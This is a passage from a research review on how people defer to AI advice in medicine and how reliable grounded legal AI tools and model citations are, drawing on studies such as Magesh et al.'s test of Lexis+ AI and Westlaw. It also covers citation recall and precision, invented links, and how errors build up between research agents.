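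Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" participants among them, meaning people who got cases right only when the AI was right. Both groups did the same task, but the measure also counts people as deferential if they would have missed the hard cases anyway. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the most deferential users were the worst at the task without AI, a finding affected by the same flaw. Among lay people, the deferential group started at 65.8% accuracy and the others at 72.5%, but some of that gap may come from how deference was defined.

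In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, lead author Orson Xu plausibly suggests that knowledge should help because an expert can test an explanation against what they already know, while for a less experienced user the explanation may become part of the evidence. If so, experts should be more vulnerable when they see the explanation before forming a view, and his data offer some support for this. Among physicians with written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 points higher when the AI's suggestion came first. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 points and was not statistically significant. Yet by the end of the second round, the order made no significant difference to overall accuracy in either group.

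There is little evidence that knowing about AI, as opposed to knowing about skin or mammograms, helps. Everyone in Qazi's trial had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial shows that the training did not remove the problem, but not whether it reduced it. A 2023 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and his co-authors, one of those Blanchard and colleagues list, did compare trained and untrained users. They gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem that they had designed to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% solved it, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had a short training in how to use it.

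The training may have raised the consultants' trust in the tool more than their ability to catch its mistakes. People learn which answers to doubt from a description of where the system tends to fail, not from a course on writing better prompts. Sheikh, Alizai and their co-authors have since tried a behavioral nudge on 72 AI-trained physicians using ChatGPT-5.1.

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether their answers are right. Teng's students rated their confidence on a three-point scale, averaging 1.42 without an explanation, 1.90 with a correct one and 1.92 with a misleading one. Students who read misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who looked at mammograms again with AI output changed their confidence in 19.2%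 of readings but changed their rating of the mammogram in only 9.7%. Their confidence rose much more often than it fell, although a second look without AI might have had a similar effect.

In Xu's study, by contrast, written explanations helped physicians' accuracy less than the bare verdict did, but brought their confidence closer to their actual accuracy. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations. Advice to check whenever you feel unsure may therefore work tolerably well for an experienced doctor, but it would fail the people who most need it, because a misleading explanation removes their doubt.

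### The cost of rejecting good advice

The program's help raised the average accuracy of Xu's lay participants from 69.7% to 75.8%, despite their deference to it. With a written explanation, their accuracy rose 13.4 points when the program was right and fell 21.1 points when it was wrong. If people respond the same way whatever the program's accuracy, they would break even with one that was right about 61% of the time, and this one was right 83% of the time. Deferring to a fairly accurate program is therefore a reasonable policy for someone who can't judge a mole. However, most of the gain came from recognizing harmless moles, and a missed melanoma does far more harm than an unnecessary visit to a doctor.

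*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports a similar balance of benefit and harm from a program that detects fractures in children's X-rays. The program led inexperienced doctors to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. If the doctors had ignored the program, they would have kept the right diagnoses but left the wrong ones uncorrected.

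Doctors sometimes gain almost nothing from a capable model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial published in 2024 by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, gave some physicians access to a language model and let others use only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Doctors would probably have done better if they had read and accepted more of its output.

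Members of the public do no better. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to work out what was wrong in one of ten medical scenarios and what to do about it. Some used one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

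Underreliance accounts for only part of that gap. Users often gave the models incomplete information, so they received worse answers than the models produced from the full scenario. But users also failed to follow some correct suggestions because they could not tell which of several was right. The same lack of knowledge that leads people to accept a fabrication can lead them to reject a correct answer.

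### From experiments to ordinary use

Most of these experiments showed participants far more errors than people see when using current systems. Every explanation in Teng's misleading group was wrong, as were half of the recommendations in Qazi's flawed group and 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram study. Xu's study is closer to ordinary use because its errors were real mistakes by the program, but a sixth of the verdicts that lay people saw were still wrong.

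High error rates in these studies exaggerate the total harm, but they may understate how readily people accept each error. Someone who meets three bad recommendations in 75 minutes has more reason to become suspicious than someone who has had a hundred good answers in a row. The small samples add uncertainty, particularly in Qazi's trial, which had 22 doctors in each group.

A doctor with a real patient can also ask questions, order tests and see whether a treatment works, which a written case does not allow. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* gives some evidence from real consultations. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. There were also no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans.

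This usefully balances the experiments, because it suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison tests for systematic differences across many notes, so it would be unlikely to reveal a doctor who accepted the occasional wrong details that a mostly reliable system produces.

### Whether skill declines with use

Expertise may also protect people less over time if they stop practicing the skills they need for checking. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of this among experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Before the centers introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without the system, the figure was 22.4%.

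The decline is large enough to matter to patients, but the study compared two periods without randomizing anyone. The patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between them. The system marks images, so the decline may not carry over to people who work with text.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who could use a GPT-4 chatbot did much better on math practice problems. When the researchers took the chatbot away, these students scored 17% lower on an exam than students who had never had it. A second version of the chatbot, which gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the answers, largely avoided this loss.

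The students had failed to acquire a skill, a danger that Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) call "never skilling" in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*. They distinguish it from deskilling, in which experienced clinicians lose skills they already had. They compare Teng's trial with a study by Xin and colleagues, who followed 372 senior medical students using AI tools under the supervision of senior clinicians during 12 months of clinical rotations. Students who engaged more with the tools later reported more knowledge of AI, which was associated with higher scores for critical thinking.

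Xin's results may differ from those of Bastani's Turkish experiment because of the supervision, or because Xin's students had to work through cases instead of receiving answers. The difference may also come from the measurements, since Xin's students rated themselves and Bastani's took an exam. The exam result deserves more weight because confidence was a poor guide to accuracy among Teng's students.

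Neither Budzyń nor Bastani tested whether people became worse at spotting a machine's mistakes. But checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing one, so a radiologist who no longer reads mammograms unaided, or a lawyer who no longer reads rulings, would probably catch fewer errors, even if they looked just as willingly.

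## How far does grounding answers in documents reduce fabrication?

If readers catch few errors, it makes sense to reduce the number the model makes. Grounding gives the model documents and requires it to base its answer on them, so it no longer has to produce a date or a case name from memory. The most common form is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches passages and the model answers from them. Much of the detailed evidence on RAG comes from legal research tools, whose makers adopted it in 2023 and marketed it as a remedy for invented cases.

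### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Suppose a lawyer asks which test US federal courts apply to challenged state abortion restrictions. Until 2022, the answer was the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. That year, the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and courts now ask only whether the state had a rational basis for the law. A typical RAG system handles the question in five steps, and each can go wrong.

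1. **Splitting.** The system cuts every document in its collection into passages, often a few paragraphs long. If the collection ends in 2021, *Dobbs* is missing and no later step can recover it. A badly placed cut can also separate a description of the undue burden test from the sentence explaining that courts have abandoned it.
2. **Indexing.** A small model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The embedding captures the topic of a passage much better than its legal standing. A ruling from 1995 and one from 2023 may look almost alike.
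3. **Searching.** The system converts the question in the same way and ranks the passages by similarity. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. A ruling on abortion under a state's own constitution would score highly, but it answers a different question.
4. **Selecting.** The system puts the best few passages into the model's prompt, together with the question. If they all predate *Dobbs*, the model receives an outdated rule from genuine sources.
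5. **Writing.** The model composes an answer from the passages. It can still misread them or add something from its training, which contains three decades of writing about undue burden.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool from LexisNexis, wrongly gave the undue burden test for abortion restrictions as current law. The tool linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real ruling that no court has overturned, but its answer relied on that ruling's description of *Casey*, which has been overruled. A lawyer who checked only that *Reynolds* existed and was still good law would have missed the error.

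A missing document is less dangerous if the system declines to answer, but models often answer anyway. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this with passages from court opinions that cite an earlier case. Each passage had a blank where the judge had stated the earlier case's holding, the point of law it decided, and the model had to choose the right holding from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct choice was "none of these". Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Even the best of the six, the low-priced Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so more than a third of the time. Most were small or cheap models running with little reasoning, and stronger ones may do better, but the test resembles what happens when a search returns similar documents without the right one.

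A developer who improves only the search for documents will leave many of the model's misreadings of them in place. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model write cited answers to 63 research questions. The collection held every paper that a good answer should cite, but the search found fewer than half of them. Showing the model 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400 raised the share of cited claims that their sources supported from 45% to 58%, while the share of relevant papers cited stayed near 40%. When Chaganti supplied the right papers directly, the model cited more of them, but its sources still supported only 58% of its claims. This is a single-author preprint in which another program judged support, so we can infer little about commercial products from these percentages.

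### The 2024 test of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale ran the best-known test of grounded tools. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and preregistered them, filing them publicly before the test so they couldn't select the ones that produced embarrassing answers. In spring 2024, they put the questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They also asked GPT-4 without giving it any documents. The products have changed since, so the results describe only the versions tested.

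Eighty of the questions covered general research, including practice questions for the bar exam, and 70 concerned law that differed between courts or had recently changed. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on someone's solar panels.

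The researchers graded the answers by hand. They called an answer hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source did not support. An answer was incomplete if the tool refused, missed the question, or gave correct information without a source. Only a correct answer with proper sources counted as accurate. Another grader scored 48 answers without seeing the original grades and gave the same grade to 85% of them.

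| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | over 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but for the two Thomson Reuters products, much of the advantage came from answering fewer questions. Only Lexis+ AI gave direct answers that were significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison also somewhat disadvantaged GPT-4, because the researchers instructed it to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discourages a model from admitting that it doesn't know.

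The range of 17% to 33% includes more than fabrication, although it is often quoted as a fabrication rate. For example, an answer counts as hallucinated if the tool accurately repeats an outdated rule from a ruling it retrieved. The figures also count answers rather than claims, so a long answer with one error counts the same as one with five.

The researchers inferred the likely causes of the hallucinated answers from the documents each tool had retrieved, though they could not see which passages reached the model. The shares for each cause overlap because some answers had several causes.

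| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply (wrong court, place, statute or date) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly or misread the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model agreed with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's errors came mostly from failing to find the right law, while Westlaw's tool often found relevant rulings but misstated them. RAG systems therefore have different weaknesses, and results for one product don't reliably predict results for another.

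### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's tool. It compared Lexis+ AI, which searches case law, with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only how-to articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported critics' objection that these products have different purposes. Thomson Reuters also complained that Practical Law was the wrong tool for such questions. The criticism was fair, but the company had turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's tool.

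Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the revised study came out within days. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33% of the questions, more than the product the company had called unsuitable. According to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024), the researchers thought one reason was that Westlaw's answers were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for error.

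The company replied that its own testing showed about 90% accuracy on the questions its customers ask (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, 2024). Different questions could explain some of the gap between 90% and 42%, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard ones and acknowledge that their figures do not estimate the error rate in everyday use. The researchers released their questions, the tools' answers and the grades they gave those answers, but outsiders could not examine the company's tests.

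LexisNexis objected that the study had used an older version of its product and an unusually broad definition of hallucination. The company said it had promised only that every linked citation leads to a real document. The researchers answered that a tool could keep that promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question. RAG is good at linking to real documents, but a customer who reads "hallucination-free" in an advertisement will probably expect more.

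### From invented cases to misused ones

A grounded tool usually takes the names of its sources from a database, so it seldom cites a case that doesn't exist, but it can still make false claims about a real one. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by another judge, with a correct citation.

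Other errors in the test were harder to see. An answer from Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court ruling, *Robers v. United States*, as support for the opposite of what the Court decided. Another said a court had recognized users' property rights in an online game, when the judge had only described an announcement by the company that ran it. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force, although the ruling it cited had struck the law down.

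Looking up the case names would expose none of these errors. Someone has to read the ruling to catch the one about *Robers*. Catching others requires information that isn't in the ruling, such as whether a larger panel of the same court later reversed it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that invented cases are the simplest failure and that tests should check whether a source has the authority to support the claim, given the court, the date and the stage of the case.

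Grounding does not eliminate fabrication. Westlaw's tool produced a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules, apparently by garbling a 1996 court decision it had retrieved. Because it is attributed to a real set of rules, a fabrication like this looks much safer to rely on than an invented case.

The same pattern has since appeared in court. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a federal appeals court examined briefs that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' newer assistant. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that the briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The court held that the lawyer should have checked the briefs himself.

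Alexander (2026), who heads reliability for Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, writes in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* that a fabricated case is relatively easy to recognize once someone tries to verify it, but a real case cited for the wrong point can be more dangerous because everything about it looks right.

Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors. Of these, 933 (42%) included a real authority that did not support the claim, a large share for an error that is harder to detect. The count doesn't show that grounding caused the errors, because it doesn't separate grounded tools from ordinary chatbots.

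### Error rates in newer systems

*HalluHard* (2026) tested recent models on 950 opening questions in four difficult fields, each leading to a conversation of several turns. An automatic judge followed the models' citations and read the sources in full. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in just over 30% with it, which suggests that search removes about half of the errors. GPT-5.2-thinking with search also hallucinated in about 30% of cases. The questions were hard by design, so most users would probably see fewer errors. Errors became more frequent later in a conversation, as the models built on their earlier mistakes.

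Fabrication rates are far lower when the model works from a closed set of data. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) had models explore company filings, hospital records and data on people's daily behavior, and report what they found. On average, 4.08% of the findings from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.85% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro could not be derived from the data, and most of the models tested had no such findings. These figures aren't comparable with those from *HalluHard*, which used different tasks and a different definition. Still, they suggest that grounding works best when the supplied material contains the answer and the instructions forbid going beyond it.

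The remaining errors in the hospital records show why a low rate can still matter. Some database queries returned only part of a patient's medication list, and models filled the gap with other drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the same condition. Such a list would look complete and medically sensible, and a doctor could discover the mistake only by checking the full record, because medical knowledge would make the added drugs seem more plausible.

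Newer legal tools have done reasonably well in an outside test, though the test measured accuracy rather than fabrication. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, collected answers to 200 US legal research questions in July 2025 for its *VLAIR* report. Law firms supplied the questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product each came from. Three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT, which searched the open web, scored 80%. The specialist tools averaged six points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources.

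This result weakens the case for selling legal databases as the main safeguard. Thomson Reuters' *When AI Hallucinations Hit the Courtroom* advertises accuracy above 95% for systems built on curated legal content and 60% to 70% for the alternative. In the Vals test, specialist content improved the sources but not the answers. When ChatGPT could not find a particular judgment or law, it said so but often answered from its own knowledge anyway, which would leave a reader with no source to check.

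The Vals test did not include the products that Magesh and colleagues had examined, so it can't show whether those improved. Its results may also make the market look better than it is, because vendors could withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Thomson Reuters has since had lawyers review CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks. Alexander reports that the lawyers preferred CoCounsel's work to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks, but gives no error rate.

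Newer models do not reliably invent less when they answer without documents. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five recent models and found that 3.63% to 5.02% of the software packages (ready-made code that programmers install) they named did not exist, depending on the model. The best model in an earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59% in 2024. The worst models have improved, but the best rate has barely changed, so developers still have reason to supply documents.

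### Whether grounding makes review easier

Vendors argue that grounding helps reviewers as well as models. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, Thomson Reuters has made verification the main selling point of its rebuilt CoCounsel, which links every citation to a source the lawyer can open and read. This is an advantage over a chatbot that answers from memory and leaves the reader to find a source. Lexis+ AI also leaves a citation unlinked when it can't find a match in the company's collection, which gives even an inexperienced reader a reason to be suspicious.

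Even when an answer is grounded in documents, someone has to check each claim against its source, so a longer answer takes more work to check. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that Paul Weiss, a large law firm, spent nearly a year and a half testing a legal AI product. The firm did not develop hard measures of the benefit, because checking the output took so much effort that any gain in efficiency was difficult to measure.

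Citations can also be missing where readers need them most. Magesh and colleagues found many instances of Westlaw's tool stating a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool wrote its answer first, then added citations and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to keep bad cases out of the citations removed the citation that would have exposed the error.

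Readers may also be less likely to doubt the errors that remain. In Xu's skin cancer study, explanations that applied real medical criteria made wrong verdicts more persuasive. Linking a wrong claim to a real ruling could have a similar effect, although that study did not test links. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found that all five models they tested as citation checkers also struggled with the subtler kinds of these errors.

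To settle whether grounding helps overall, a study would have to measure the fabrication rate, f, and the share of fabrications that readers catch, d, both with and without documents. Neither of the main legal tests did this. The graders in Magesh's study were experts looking for errors, and those in the Vals test had reference answers, so the results show how often the tools were wrong but not how often a busy lawyer would have noticed.

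Even without that study, the formula for undetected fabrications gives a limit on how much harm subtler errors could do. Suppose search halves f, as it roughly did for hallucinations in *HalluHard*. If readers caught a share d of fabrications before, the number that go undetected rises only if that share falls below 2d − 1.

| Share caught without grounding | Share readers must still catch for grounding to break even |
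|---|---|
| 90% | 80% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 50% or less | 0% |

Journals and arXiv's moderators each stopped well under half of non-existent references, so grounding would almost certainly help where checking is that weak. It is more likely to increase undetected errors in a firm whose staff used to look up every case. If they caught 90 of 100 fabrications when many were invented cases, they missed 10. If grounding halved the errors to 50, but staff caught only 70% of them because most were now misread rulings, they would miss 15.

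## How reliable are the citations that models give?

Search gives a model real documents to cite, but its citations can still be wrong, and the likely errors depend on how the system produces the citations. Readers usually can't tell which method was used, because a link looks the same whether the system copied it from a page it had just retrieved or the model wrote the address from memory.

### Four ways to produce a citation

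A model working from memory can invent a source or a quotation, or cite a real work that is irrelevant. Access to a search tool doesn't prevent these errors, because a model can answer without using it.

Some systems write the answer first and then search for sources to cite. If software copies the links from the search results, the sources will exist. But the search starts from a claim the model has already made, and it may find pages that discuss the same topic without showing that the claim is true.

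In a typical RAG system, the model reads retrieved passages and writes the answer and its citations together. In the safest version, the model writes only a passage's number and software turns the number into a link. The model can then cite the wrong passage but can't invent a source. If it writes out the web address or the author and title, it can make them up.

A quotation-first system selects exact quotations from the documents, then builds the answer around them. A program can compare each quotation with the document and reject any that doesn't match word for word. This prevents invented quotations, but the model can still quote out of context or draw a conclusion that the quotation doesn't support.

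| How the system produces the citation | Can the source be invented? | Can a quotation be invented? | Can a real source fail to support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attached after the answer | Only if the model writes the link itself | Yes | Yes |
| Written with retrieved passages | Only if the model writes the link itself | Yes | Yes |
| Quotation first, with a word-for-word check | No | No | Yes |

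### Citation recall and precision

Researchers usually grade citations by recall and precision. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. Suppose a model makes four claims about the Sydney Harbour Bridge and cites five hypothetical sources, labeled A to E.

| Claim | Sources cited | Sources that support it | Full support? |
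|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in March 1932 | A, B | A, B | Yes |
| Sixteen workers died building it | C, D | C | Yes |
| The arch contains 39,000 tonnes of steel | E | None (E gives only its length) | No |
| It carries trains as well as cars | None | None | No |

citation recall = 2 supported claims / 4 claims = 50%

citation precision = 3 supporting citations / 5 citations = 60%

All four claims are true, so a recall of 50% doesn't mean that half the answer is false. A developer can also improve one measure in ways that worsen the other. A model that cites a source only for its safest claim may have perfect precision but very low recall. Attaching every source to every claim would raise recall but lower precision.

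### Existence, support and use

One can check whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the model actually used it. The last is the hardest to establish from outside. A developer can test it by removing the cited passage, or changing a fact in it, and seeing whether the answer changes.

A source can support a claim even if the model didn't use it. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined a model's report that included a sentence about how much Japanese consumers would pay for safer food. Parts of the sentence had no basis in the notes the model had received, but the cited study discussed some of them. The model had probably drawn on its training. This doesn't harm a reader who checks the sentence, but a model that works this way doesn't use its documents to correct its memory when it is wrong.

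Even systems built around search may rely heavily on memory. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave models ten tools for searching biomedical databases and asked them unsolved research questions. On one of the harder sets, GLM-5.1 used no tools for 65% of questions and DeepSeek-V4 used none for 62%. On another hard set, blocking the tools lowered GPT-5.5's score only from 66.7% to 60.8%. This small drop suggests that retrieved documents contributed little, though the evidence is indirect because the scores are for whole answers rather than citations.

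### How often the source exists

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, followed links given by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. When a link failed, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had never saved the page, they counted the link as invented. By this rule, 3.0% to 13.3% of each system's links were invented. The researchers call these figures minimums, but they could be too high, because a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would also count as invented.

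Two of the ten systems were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Together they invented 10.7% of their links, versus 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. The gap comes entirely from Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its links and supplied nearly three quarters of the two agents' total. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, below the average for ordinary search.

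Dead links also give a clue to how a system produces its citations. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had once led to real pages, so the agent may have copied addresses from an outdated index. The archive held no record of any of the dead links from four other OpenAI models. Those models may have made up the addresses, although the sample was only 300 to 400 links per model.

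These ten systems are no longer current. In a second test, which used questions from 32 fields, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links and 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failed. These figures include links to real pages that had gone offline. Claude's failure rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare, where a reader is more likely to need the source.

Invented sources were much rarer among Jeong's biomedical agents. Only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations led to no record, probably because the search tools returned an identifier the agent could copy. The exception was GLM-5.1, where about 15% of identifiers did not exist, mostly clinical trial numbers it had given from memory. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because his program had counted temporary database failures as missing records. Anyone who automates this test needs to retry failed lookups before calling a source fabricated.

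A model can also cite a real source but get its details wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for complete bibliography entries for 931 papers. The models had each paper's title and first author, and could search the web. They got 83.6% of individual fields (author, year, journal and so on) right, but only 50.9% of entries were entirely correct.

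The errors were clustered in certain entries. If they had fallen on fields at random, fewer than a quarter of entries would have been entirely correct. The researchers found that author, title and venue were often wrong together because the model had described a different work. Other entries had a single wrong field. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, which suggests that the models relied on memory even when search was available. When the models revised their entries against records fetched from a bibliographic database, the share of entirely correct entries rose to 78.3%.

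Most of those errors are slips rather than fabrications. Every request in the test also named a real paper, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would invent one when asked to find its own sources.

### How often the source supports the claim

Jeong then checked whether the biomedical citations supported their claims. In one case, an agent reported that mRNA vaccines remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited a record number from PubMed, a database of medical papers. The number belonged to a real article about eye disease. The figure was roughly right, and the agent named the correct trial in its text, but the citation was useless for checking the figure.

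A language model compared each claim with the title and abstract of the cited paper and classified 15.9% of the real papers as not supporting the claim. A second model, from another company, classified 10.6% this way. No medical experts have checked these classifications, and a preliminary check by non-experts flagged fewer citations than the models did. All the citations came from three openly available models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4), so the rates may not apply to the strongest commercial systems.

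The result also depends heavily on how strictly one defines support. In the paper's table, 37.4% of the citations fully supported their claim and 46.7% partly did, so citation precision rises from 37.4% to 84.1% if partial support counts. This split is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives the partial group as 28.1%.

Checking only whether sources exist misses nearly all of these faults. At Jeong's rates, 1,000 citations would include 7 to sources that don't exist and about 158 to real sources that don't support the claim. Looking up every source would catch 7 of the 165 bad citations, so d, the share caught, would be about 4%. With the second judge's lower estimate, d would be about 6%.

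Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 chatbot answers to news questions and found significant sourcing problems in 31%. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on the study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

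Besides unsupported claims, that figure includes answers without any source and answers that credited a broadcaster without linking to it. Gemini had significant problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%.

Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. It also often used phrases such as "according to CBC News" while linking to other outlets or to nothing. The questions may have encouraged this. Each began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, so Gemini may have named the broadcaster even when it drew on other sources.

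Some answers listed sources that they didn't visibly use. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but referred to only three. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that seem thorough but don't support the answer. A long list of sources is therefore poor evidence that an answer is well founded.

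The broadcasters have a stake in these results, since they call in their report for more control over how AI companies use their work. But they give many specific examples that anyone can check, and other tests have found similar problems. Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that a Polish replication produced results close to the international ones.

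Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* describes a harsher test by Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal. Every day for a month, Roy asked seven chatbots for Quebec's five main news stories. Although his prompt explicitly asked for the address of a specific article for each story, only 311 of the 839 links he received led to an article, and only 142 (17% of all links) led to one that matched the chatbot's summary. This was one person's assessment of one narrow task.

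Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, put 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the answers were usually right, but Full Fact's chief executive said they were often incomplete or weakly sourced. The article gives no rate for bad citations, so it doesn't show whether they have become less common since the EBU's and Roy's 2025 results.

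### How errors build up between agents

A deep research system often divides its work among several agents, each a model with its own task. A searcher summarizes web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report from the notes. The orchestrator may never receive the original pages. If each of these three steps corrupted 10% of the claims, about 73% would reach the report intact.

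Hirsch and colleagues traced how this happened in a report about the US Space Force.

1. The search tool summarized several articles about a new office for operations near the Moon. It added a commitment to share tracking data with NASA and allied countries, which none of the articles contained.
2. The researcher repeated the commitment in its notes and attached links to two of the articles.
3. The orchestrator reduced it to "plans to integrate tracking data into shared SSA databases" (SSA is space situational awareness) and gave three links.

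Both the researcher and the orchestrator had summarized their material faithfully, so comparing either one's output with its input would reveal no error. The reader receives an invented claim with links to three real articles. To find the mistake, someone would have to read the articles and notice that the commitment isn't in them.

Summarizing can also remove the details that would reveal a fabrication. In another chain, a researcher invented a procedure for scheduling capacity on Google's cloud service, including commands, and cited a real page of Google's documentation. A programmer who tried the commands would have found that they didn't work. But the orchestrator condensed the procedure into a general recommendation with no commands to test.

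Hirsch and colleagues measured such errors by running three leading open-source research systems on 20 questions. GPT-5 mini first checked whether each claim's citations supported it. If they didn't, their program worked backward from the report, comparing each agent's output with what that agent had received, until it found a mistake. On a sample of 50 sentences, the program's label matched the human verdict 76% of the time.

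Low recall had different causes in the three systems. The last column below is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying the share of claims without full support by the share of traced errors that were hallucinations. A hallucination here is a sentence that the agent's own input did not fully support.

| System | Citation recall | Hallucinations among traced errors | Estimated share of claims hallucinated |
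|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | 88% |

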